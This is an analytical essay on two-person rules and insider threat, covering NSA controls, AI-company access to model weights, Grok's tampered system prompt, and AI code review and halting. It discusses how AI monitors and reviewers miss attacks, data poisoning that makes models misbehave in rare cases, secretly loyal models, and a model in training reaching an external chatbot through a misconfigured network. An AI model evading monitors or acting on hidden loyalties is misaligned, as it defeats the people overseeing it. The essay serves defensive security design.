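In July 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a "two-man rule" for the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators. Each could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The NSA had also locked its server rooms and now required a team of two to enter them. According to CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA*, Alexander warned that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix and that some small ones had only one administrator. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, compared the approach to the handling of nuclear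 weapons, where "we don't let people all by themselves do anything".

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called the two-person rule effective but expensive. The Navy had adopted a similar rule for encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. The rule is harder to apply to administrators, who type commands for hours, than to keys, which are physical objects that two people can watch. One reader of Schneier's blog predicted that one administrator would do the work while the other played with a phone.

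In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier pointed out that two-person control can double personnel costs. He thought it better to reduce the number of people an organization has to trust, and Alexander was trying to cut the NSA's administrators by 90 percent. But cutting administrators leaves fewer people to pair. If the NSA went from 1,000 administrators to 100 and paired them all, it would have only 50 teams.

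Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check on the NSA's progress. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers seven of the 40 measures that the agency began after the leaks. The auditors visited four sites, which were not a statistical sample.

| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Develop and document a new model of system administration | Effectively implemented |
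| Assess the number of system administrators | Effectively implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly implemented |
| Use technology to oversee the activities of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
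| Reduce the number of people authorized to transfer data with removable media | Not effectively implemented |

Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had fully implemented two of the seven and partly implemented two more. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that sites followed consistent procedures to authorize entry to machine rooms. But the NSA had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside the rooms. At three of the four sites (in Texas, Utah and North Carolina), the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment.

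A two-person rule at the door does little if the racks inside are open, because either person can reach a machine while the other is looking elsewhere. The railway that lost its gold in 1855 had a similar problem with the second locks on its safes. Alexander's rule also called for a second administrator at the keyboard, but none of the seven measures required one, so the audit does not show how well that half of the rule worked.

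Before the leaks, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. It kept its list of people allowed to use removable media by hand, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted that permission reapply. It treated the number of applications as a reduction from an earlier estimate that it could not support, and then approved more and more people over the following year. An organization cannot work out its defector threshold for a theft if it does not know who can carry data out.

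In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that the agency had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly done. The NSA accepted all their recommendations but called its work "a good news story", given the size of its network and the speed of its response. It argued that several layers of defense had reduced the danger, even though no single measure could remove it. The auditors agreed that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders, but said the agency should have planned how to measure its progress.

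### Where a second person is practical

An AI data center contains thousands of specialized chips. Technicians repair the machines on site, while administrators and engineers control the software from elsewhere, so a two-person rule for entering the building does not affect most of the people who could do harm. The table gives rough estimates of the cost of requiring a second approver for five acts that one person could otherwise perform alone.

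| Act | Possible second approver | Extra staff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a server hall | Another technician on site | More than four people per site | Small if both are on shift |
| Removing hardware | A guard who checks it against a work order | Few | Minutes per item |
| Changing low-level software | An engineer who reviews and signs the exact version | Some, but one review covers many machines | Hours or days |
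| Starting a large computing job | Someone outside the team that wants it | Few if small jobs are exempt | Minutes or hours |
| Refusing or delaying a shutdown | None, since others need a way to shut down without him | Several people able to halt | None |

Requiring two people for entry can mean keeping one extra technician on site at all times, which takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A large data center may already have enough technicians on every shift, but a small one would face the same problem as the NSA with its lone administrators. It would be cheaper for a colleague elsewhere to unlock only the rack named in a work order and watch the repair by camera. This would also deal with the open racks that the auditors found, though the colleague could not physically intervene.

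Removing hardware is most dangerous when the hardware stores data permanently. A storage drive keeps its data when the power goes off, while a chip's working memory generally does not. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, so the technicians who handle drives should have no access to the keys. Two people can also witness the destruction of failed drives, so the guard does not have to decide whether a drive leaving the building is really broken.

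Low-level software includes firmware, the code that starts a machine and controls its components before the operating system takes over. Someone who changes it may be able to read what the machine processes and hide the change from ordinary monitoring. Requiring two people to sign each version is practical because the same version goes to many machines. The machines should reject any version without both signatures, and no single person should be able to change which signatures they accept.

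Scheduling software could require a second person's approval for computing jobs above a certain size. Requiring it for every job would severely slow a research company, because engineers start small experiments all the time. The limit has to apply to the total number of chips one person or project is using at the same time. If a limit of 1,000 chips applied only to individual jobs, a defector could submit 20 jobs of 100 chips each and use 2,000 without approval.

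### Security levels

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for AI companies according to the attackers they can withstand. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs. One at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 could withstand a government that had made it a priority target. In *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun some work on SL4. She based her estimate on her own dealings with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

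Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025, she said the group aimed to make SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years. Many engineering problems were still unsolved, and she did not know whether a company could still run its models for customers at that level. SL5 might involve cutting data centers off from outside networks, and it would require much simpler computer systems, since every added component gives an attacker another way in.

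Some of the obstacles she describes would also make two-person rules harder to staff. Government security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its technical employees are not US citizens. Restricting each employee to a small part of the work, as secret government programs do, would slow research too much. Engineers also do not want to move to the desert to be near the data centers. If they stay away, the second person in the server hall will usually be another technician, who may not understand what the engineers' software is doing.

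Model weights are in one respect easier to guard than research secrets. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a second person can control the few places where that much data could leave. But Thiergart pointed out that an important research secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which an employee could memorize.

### Whose insiders?

AI companies often run their models in data centers that belong to someone else. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy by doing so. Anthropic had introduced stronger protections that May with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as meant to protect the model's weights against attackers other than governments.

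Anthropic's policy promised a high degree of protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". But on 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. The dispute was over whether the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run Claude, count as insiders.

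Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's own employees. On his reading, the policy obliges Anthropic to withstand an espionage team from one of its cloud providers. He thought such a team could extract the weights if a senior executive at the provider supported it, because it could falsify access records and work on a running machine without interference. He considered an attempt unlikely, at about 6 percent over the following year, but not implausible given how much a competitor's best model might be worth.

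Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions. Another employee cited a US government definition to argue that people with authorized access at a cloud provider are also insiders. On that reading, the exclusion of 14 May covers Habryka's scenario and Anthropic has kept its promise.

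The second employee later explained that he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he was unsure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". A technician or executive may be able to reach a machine without being authorized to see the weights on it. If such people are not insiders, the policy's promise covers attacks by them. The employee guessed that they would find such an attack quite difficult, but he was not confident. Habryka thought that they could succeed.

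The two readings also leave very different numbers of people outside the promise. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if everyone at the providers with access to the machines is counted, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access to weights, and said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point.

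A rule that pairs two Anthropic employees does not stop a cloud technician who can reach the model weights without either of them. If that technician needs only his own manager's approval, two people at the cloud provider can reach the weights without anyone at Anthropic. To make this harder, the technician should need consent from someone at Anthropic, so that the two people work for different companies. Safe-deposit boxes divide control in the same way. This arrangement is also harder for an executive to subvert, since an executive at one company cannot give orders to staff at the other.

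### Approval across companies

Google Cloud's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let a customer approve or refuse requests by the provider's staff to see the customer's data. Both have exceptions, such as some emergencies and legal demands. They also depend on the provider to send every request through the system, so they protect a customer better against a curious support engineer than against a determined executive.

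Amazon removes its staff's access to customers' data instead of asking customers to approve it. A commenter who answered Habryka described the company's Nitro System, which gives employees, whatever their rank, no way to reach that data on a running machine. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centers would need to resist such attackers, and took it as a sign that data centers did not yet meet that standard.

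Hardware that needs several people's authorization also exists, but mainly for guarding cryptographic keys, such as the internet's root key. An AI company could encrypt its weights and have such a device release the key only when employees of both the company and its cloud provider approve. This would control where the model starts running, but once a machine has decrypted the weights, their safety depends on that machine.

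Researchers have also proposed AI chips that would run large jobs only with a current license signed by several parties, such as the chip's owner and a regulator. These chips are still designs. They could stop a data center's owner from starting a forbidden job alone, but signers could also block legitimate work by withholding a signature. A flaw in the licensing circuit could affect every chip of that type.

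### Halting and restarting

Any one of several people should be able to halt a dangerous job, because halting it is a protective act. Restarting it should require more than one person; otherwise a lone defector could immediately undo the halt.

Suppose that n people share the authority, that any h of them can halt a job and that any r can restart it. Defectors who want to keep the job running can either prevent the halt, which takes n − h + 1 of them, or reverse it, which takes r. The number they need is the smaller of the two:

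D = min(n − h + 1, r).

The table applies this to a group of five.

| Rule for halting | Rule for restarting | People needed to halt | Defectors needed to keep the job running | Refusals that block a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1-of-5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1-of-5 | 2-of-5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 3-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If any one of five people can halt a job but two can restart it, an adversary needs only two defectors, not five. The third and fourth rows both require three defectors, but the third is much safer in practice because one person who sees the danger can halt the job at once. Under the fourth, a halt fails if three people are asleep, unreachable or unconvinced, even if none of them is a defector.

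A delay before every restart would help further. The formula assumes that the defectors' restart takes effect before anyone can halt the job again. If restarting took 30 minutes and alerted all five people, any honest one could stop it, much as a missile crew can cancel another crew's lone launch vote.

A needless halt can be expensive. If a job uses 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, every idle hour costs $20,000. A training job can usually resume from its last saved copy, so the operator loses little else, but halting a service that hospitals or banks rely on could hurt people. Operators may therefore want separate controls for training and for services in use. If someone keeps halting a job for no reason, any three of the five could vote to remove that person's authority to halt it. Under the rule in the third row, this power would not lower the threshold, because three defectors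 can already restart the job.

The people who can halt a job should also have separate ways to do it. For example, an engineer at the AI company can stop the job through the scheduling software, and a technician at the cloud provider can cut the power to the machines. If all five instead press buttons that send a message through the same program, that program's administrator can block the halt alone.

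## AI companies

An employee of an AI company can do serious damage from his desk by copying a model's weights, altering the code that trains the next model, or rewriting the instructions a chatbot follows. AI companies have described requiring a second person's approval for some of these acts, but seldom in enough detail to show how well the requirement works.

### Anthropic's two-party control

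Anthropic has given an unusually detailed account of its two-person rule for access to model weights. Under the system it described in May 2025, an employee who needs access must verify their identity with a physical security key and justify the request. A second person must authorize the request when it is made. The permission expires after a limited time.

The device stops an outsider who has stolen only a password, and the second person stops an employee who cannot explain why he wants the weights. The time limit prevents thefts like the one at Sky Mavis, where hackers used a permission that nobody had revoked.

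Anthropic says it uses a two-person rule for access to model weights so that a break-in to one employee's account is less likely to expose them. The rule protects less well against a defector, who can make a plausible request. When an engineer needs the weights every week, a colleague who has approved 20 honest requests has little reason to refuse the next one. The colleague also approves only the access, not what the engineer does with it afterwards.

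A limit on how fast data can leave the system covers part of this gap. If W is the size of the weights, r the fastest rate at which data can leave and T the length of each permission, a thief who can send data out only while he has permission needs

W / (r × T)

permissions to send out a full copy. Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes, the limit is 1 megabyte per second and each permission lasts eight hours. The thief can then send out about 29 gigabytes at a time, so he needs about 70 permissions and more than three weeks of continuous copying. These figures are only illustrative. In May 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to reach rates low enough to make theft very difficult only "over time".

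Anthropic does not promise that these measures will stop a determined insider. Its promise excludes "sophisticated insiders," a category that includes almost everyone who would use the two-party system. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against such people, and it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work. Any exception that lets one person reach the weights alone lets a single defector defeat the rule, however carefully everyone else follows it.

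Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extends the second approval to "other sensitive resources" besides weights. Anthropic also requires people with privileged cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour. It still excluded sophisticated insiders, saying that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. It withheld some details of the approval system for public safety reasons.

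By then Anthropic had also dropped the lists of required controls from its safety policy, having found them too rigid. It kept the goal of protecting model weights against most attackers, and it kept the two-party rule in practice. But a company that commits only to a goal can weaken a control without breaking its policy, as long as it judges that it still meets the goal.

A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published one. It could mean that every request was legitimate, or that nobody read them. The company could find out by planting requests with weak justifications and counting how many its staff approve, much as airports test their screeners with dummy weapons.

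### What other companies have published

OpenAI mentions a similar rule in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, which gives "multi-party approval" as an example of the company's access controls for unreleased weights. The framework does not specify how many approvers are needed or who they are. OpenAI also screens its employees and contractors and monitors them for unusual activity.

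In August 2026 OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Standing privileges, which give someone permanent access, weaken a two-person rule because the holder doesn't have to make a request that a second person could refuse.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access a model's weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business needs. That rule did not restrict the core team, whose members know the weights best. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team. This reduces the number of people who could steal the model, but does not by itself prevent one of them from acting alone. Requiring a second approver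 would not protect the Llama models that Meta has released for anyone to download.

These documents are hard to compare because companies write them at different levels of detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organization METR, finds that the policies share broad elements, such as conditions for halting development and some form of oversight, but differ in approach. A company may require a second approver without saying so, or apply a stated requirement loosely.

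### Acts other than copying weights

Copying weights is the act that companies describe most carefully, but a defector may prefer one that leaves the weights where they are.

| Act | Documented second approver |
|---|---|
| Changing code | Anthropic: a human reviewer before code enters shared codebases, which include most of the code for building models but only some research code |
| Changing training data | Unclear; Anthropic's approval for "other sensitive resources" might cover it |
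| Altering a chatbot's instructions | xAI: a reviewer, with stronger checks promised in May 2025 |
| Starting a major training run | OpenAI: several senior leaders, under guidelines from September 2026 |
| Approving a release | OpenAI: a safety review, and a board committee that can halt releases |
| Disabling a safeguard | Anthropic: extra reviews for some changes to security code; unclear for customer exemptions |

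Training data is the hardest of these to protect with a second person. A defector could add documents that teach a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, and nobody can read the billions of pages that a large model learns from. A reviewer can check the program that collects the data and its list of sources, and the company can require two people to approve any batch added by hand. But a defector who controls an approved source could still put anything there.

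Someone can also disable a safeguard without changing its code. Anthropic uses separate AI models to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it exempts some vetted customers whose legitimate work would trigger the block. Its May 2025 report describes how the company checks those customers, but not how many employees must approve an exemption. If one employee can grant an exemption alone, he can switch off the safeguard for an accomplice.

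### Grok's altered instructions

Some changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, are publicly known to have avoided review. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Someone can change it without access to the weights or any new training, and the change can reach every user within minutes.

In February 2025, Grok temporarily refused to use sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). The employee had apparently thought the change would help. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it.

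At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok's replies on the social network X began to mention theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. This time xAI had a review process for such changes, but the company said someone had circumvented it. It did not name the person or say whether anyone had helped. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change and promised new measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.

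The second case is more troubling than the first because a rule existed and failed. If software had blocked every change that lacked a second approval, an employee could not have avoided the review by ignoring it. So either the review depended on employees choosing to follow it, or somebody could bypass the software.

xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat. Publication gives the company thousands of possible witnesses who do not work for it. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok receives. The XZ Utils attacker exploited a similar gap between the public source code and the package that people downloaded. Both changes to Grok were also crude. If an employee had made Grok slightly less willing to discuss a subject, users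 might not have noticed for months.

In July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused the company of tilting the chatbot to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). A second approver might have prevented the February edit but would probably have approved the July one, because the company wanted it. A two-person rule can keep an employee from speaking for the company without permission, but it cannot ensure that the company's own instructions are fair.

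### Reviews and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about approving and stopping its models than about who can access their weights. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

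OpenAI had proposed a stricter rule for training in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, for each major run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward). Several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as possible reviewers.

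With those three reviewers, the guideline amounts to a 3-of-3 rule: all three must approve the run, and any one of them can block it. That suits a dangerous act. But the reviewers are less independent than their titles suggest, because they all work for the same company, which gains if the run succeeds. If the team that wants the run also writes the safety case, the reviewers depend on one source of information, as Bybit's signers did. To correct the team's incentives, the guidelines make the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

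The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. This protects against alerts being missed while everyone is asleep, but if one person's acknowledgement is enough to keep the run going, a defector on duty could acknowledge the alert and do nothing. Requiring a second person to agree before the run continues would prevent this.

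OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to halt models during research. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. An administrator therefore can't block a halt by crashing the system, but one who could quietly alter it might still make it ignore an order to halt.

People may take much longer to decide than the system takes to act. On 20 September 2026, a model in training sent questions to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Letting the first person who examined the alert halt the job alone might have saved more than two hours, while cutting the 35 seconds to zero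 would have made almost no difference.

### When AI writes the code

Code review is a two-person rule only if two people take part. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck small edits to changes that someone had already approved. In February 2026 it reported that its staff also used Claude heavily for coding.

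The number of people who have to read a change therefore depends on how the company counts the employee who asked for it.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People who must read it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | A colleague | 2 |
| Claude, at an employee's request | A colleague | 1, or 2 if the employee reads it too |
| Claude, at an employee's request | The same employee | 1 |
| Claude, at an employee's request | Another copy of Claude | 0 |

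In February 2026 Anthropic said that humans reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. That description would fit either the second or the third row. In the second row, a defecting employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague, but in the third he can ask Claude for a harmful change and approve it himself. The record will still list both an author and a reviewer.

AI can also produce more code than people can read carefully. If AI let each engineer contribute ten times as much code per day, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need ten hours to read the same share at the same speed. People would have to read a much smaller share of the code, or read it much faster, unless most of the added code needed little attention.

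Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually shows employees the commands it wants to run and waits for approval, unless they have approved that kind of command in advance. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task, probably because employees had grown less cautious after reviewing commands that were almost never malicious. Bank checkers who approve thousands of genuine payments have the same problem. Most users also let Claude Code make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

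The best argument for AI reviewers is that they do not get bored. A model can read every change at any hour, and it has no friendship with the person who wrote it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer looks for common mistakes, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. The last check is especially useful against a defector, who usually has to describe his change as something harmless.

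Some test results support this argument. Anthropic used a similar AI supervisor to check Claude Code's actions, and in a test it caught 91 percent of 187 examples of subtle attacks. The human reviewers whom Edmundson and colleagues tested also missed flaws, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The attacks in Anthropic's test were synthetic, and older, weaker models had produced part of the material. A skilled insider who knew the company's systems might evade the supervisor more often.

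People also have to follow up on what the supervisor finds. At Anthropic, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the full records. AI review lets people focus on the cases that look most suspicious, which is better than spreading their attention thinly. But the researcher never sees a harmful act that the models misclassify as harmless.

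### Why a second copy is not a second party

A model that reviews work done by another copy of itself is not an independent reviewer. Two copies of Claude learned from the same data, so they tend to have the same blind spots. A misleading code comment that fools one copy will probably fool the other. Anyone who can change the model, or the instructions that both copies receive, can influence the author and the reviewer at once.

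Suppose, for example, that every copy of a model misses the same 5 percent of harmful changes, and that each copy independently misses 5 percent of the rest. Suppose also that a human reviewer misses half of all harmful changes, but that his mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Reviewers | Harmful changes missed |
|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 9.8% |
| Two copies | 5.2% |
| Ten copies | 5.0% |
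| One copy and one human | 4.9% |

Adding the mediocre human works slightly better than adding nine more copies, because he catches some changes that every copy misses. The advantage would shrink if he tended to overlook the same things as the model, or if he stopped reading because the model had already approved the change. It would grow against a defector who had learned which changes the model misses and made only those.

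Using a different version of the model as the reviewer helps only somewhat. In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic reviewer was Claude Opus 4.5, while staff mainly used the newer Claude Opus 4.6. In the same report, Anthropic argued that the two models were similar enough that experience with the older one indicated how the newer one would behave. That similarity is also a reason to expect them to make similar mistakes. A model from another company would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's system read its code.

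OpenAI also uses AI to review AI. It generally expects employees to use Auto-Review with its programming tool, Codex. Auto-Review judges whether an action looks dangerous and, if so, sends it back to the user. OpenAI expects models to become better at hiding flaws. Its governance framework has three risk tiers for loss of control. One example for the middle tier is a model that can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review.

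Companies can get most of the benefit of AI review by adding it to human review where the stakes are highest. Someone other than the requester should read any change to code that controls access to weights, safeguards or the approval system itself. Other changes could go through AI review with random human checks. The list of sensitive files would need the same protection as the files, because a defector who could remove a file from the list could then change that file without needing a human reviewer.

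### Leaders who can waive the rule

An executive may be able to suspend a two-person rule for everyone else. If the ordinary route to a harmful act requires d defectors, and w people together can waive the rule and then carry out the act, the threshold is

D = min(d, w).

A company may require three people to approve a training run, but if the chief executive can approve it alone, then D, the number of people who must defect, is 1. D is also 1 for US nuclear weapons, because the president alone can order their use.

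The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* openly lets the company's leaders approve or reject the safeguards that its Safety Advisory Group recommends for a powerful model. A board committee oversees the decision. The veto that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 is stronger than a right to advise, but reviewers may hesitate to use it against someone who can replace them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising the framework in August 2026. A company's leaders can usually change its internal rules as well as waive them.

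The board committee has more independence. Its four members can halt the release of a model they consider unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has pressed for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the testimony as limited evidence that the oversight is working. The testimony shows that the committee has used its power, but not what would happen if an executive refused to comply.

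In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. This gives some reason to doubt that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive is enough to check him in practice.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI systems could do these people's work instead. The paper warns about systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

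Suppose an executive at an AI company wants its next model to be secretly loyal to him. Today he might need an engineer to change the training data and a colleague to approve the change, so the plot would take three people. If AI systems that follow his instructions can do both jobs, he can carry it out alone. No coup of this kind has happened. A model that refused such requests would be an obstacle, but the executive may also have the authority to change what the model refuses.

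Executives need some power to act quickly, for example to shut down a system without waiting for a committee when an attacker is copying model weights. A company can allow this by letting one executive waive a rule for a protective act but requiring a second person to approve a waiver for a dangerous one. The second person should not report to the executive, and every waiver should expire and leave a record that the executive cannot delete.

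The second person could come from outside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing results. The assessors answer to their own organizations, which makes them a stronger check than another employee would be. But their task is to evaluate, so they can observe what the company does but cannot veto it.

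Laws could give outsiders a firmer role. OpenAI itself has written that leading AI companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. California and the European Union now require such companies to maintain written safety frameworks, and OpenAI has promised to publish any important change to its own, with reasons, within 30 days. An executive who rewrote the rule would then have to do so publicly, but he could still ignore it in secret unless an employee or an assessor reported him.

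## What the cases share, and how many defectors an AI would need

Banks, missile crews, laboratories and AI companies use two-person rules to protect different things, but attackers have defeated those rules in only a few ways. The table gives the number of people each arrangement called for, whether or not anyone enforced that number.

| What the arrangement guarded | People it called for | What enforced it | How it failed |
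|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gold, 1855 | 2 | Locks, but staff left half of them open | Thieves copied the keys |
| Minuteman missiles | 4 for a prompt launch | Keys, codes and a second launch center | No known unauthorized launch, but crews left blast doors open |
| Northern Bank's vault, 2004 | 2 | Locks | Robbers seized both managers' families |
| Barings' trading records, 1995 | 1 | Nothing | One man traded and kept the records |
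| Punjab National Bank's guarantees, 2018 | 2 | Software | Collusion or a borrowed password |
| San Francisco's network, 2008 | 1 | Nothing | One engineer kept the passwords |
| XZ Utils releases, 2024 | 1 | Nothing | A newcomer earned the post |
| Ronin's bridge, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Software | One company could supply five signatures |
| Bybit's cold wallet, 2025 | 3 of 6 | Software | A false display deceived all three signers |
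| Germanwings airliner, 2015 | 1 | Nothing | The co-pilot locked the captain out |
| Anthrax at Fort Detrick, 2001 | 1 | Nothing | A scientist worked alone, by the government's account |
| NSA documents, 2012–13 | 1 | Nothing | An administrator copied them alone |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | 2 | Habit, or software with a bypass | Someone avoided the review |
| Synthetic DNA | 2, the customer and a supplier that screens | Mostly voluntary screening | A customer can choose a supplier that does not screen |

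In six of the 14 rows, no rule required a second person. In the other eight, only the Northern Bank robbers clearly had the knowing help of everyone the rule required, and they got it by force. Two employees may have colluded at Punjab National Bank. In the rest, attackers copied keys, deceived the approvers, or found that one organization held several of the keys.

The vault in Belfast and the programs that counted signatures for Bybit and Ronin would not work without every required approval, so the thieves had to obtain real ones. But where a rule depended on habit, staff had often stopped following it before any attacker arrived.

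Attackers may have had easier methods available than recruiting a partner, so the table doesn't establish that willing partners are hard to recruit. Like the fraud survey, the table also leaves out people who gave up for lack of a partner, as well as approaches that an honest colleague turned down.

### How often the second check happens

Hospitals provide a better measure than scandals of how often people skip a rule on an ordinary day, because many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose herself, and primed if the first nurse tells her something that may influence her answer, such as the dose to expect.

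In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Second check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor counting completed checks would have concluded that nurses followed the rule more than nine times in ten, but the second nurse reached her own answer only once in a hundred times. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

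Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors. The estimate is imprecise, probably because so few doses went without a check. It is compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall in the odds of an error to a 21 percent rise. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. This may be because nurses pay more attention to checks they ask for, or because careful nurses ask for checks more often.

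Independent checks can help. In a 2026 simulation with 82 nurses, two nurses checking independently caught 78 percent of planted errors, compared with 66 percent for one nurse checking alone. But only experienced nurses benefited. Those with less than five years' experience caught noticeably fewer errors when they went first and knew a colleague would check after them than when they checked alone. Sagan expected the same kind of shirking among guards.

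Compliance varies widely at other hospitals. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed earlier research and found that nurses carried out between 52 and 97 percent of double checks. Only three of the studies they reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so even the high figures may be for checks that added little.

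*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses skip it because they consider the medicine low-risk or trust a colleague's accuracy, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior. Fieldwork on children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* suggests how the independent check turns into a primed one. Staff there met the rule requiring two nurses' signatures with a process the researchers considered "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole check for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

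In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. That position fits the evidence, and a hospital that requires fewer checks can give each one more time.

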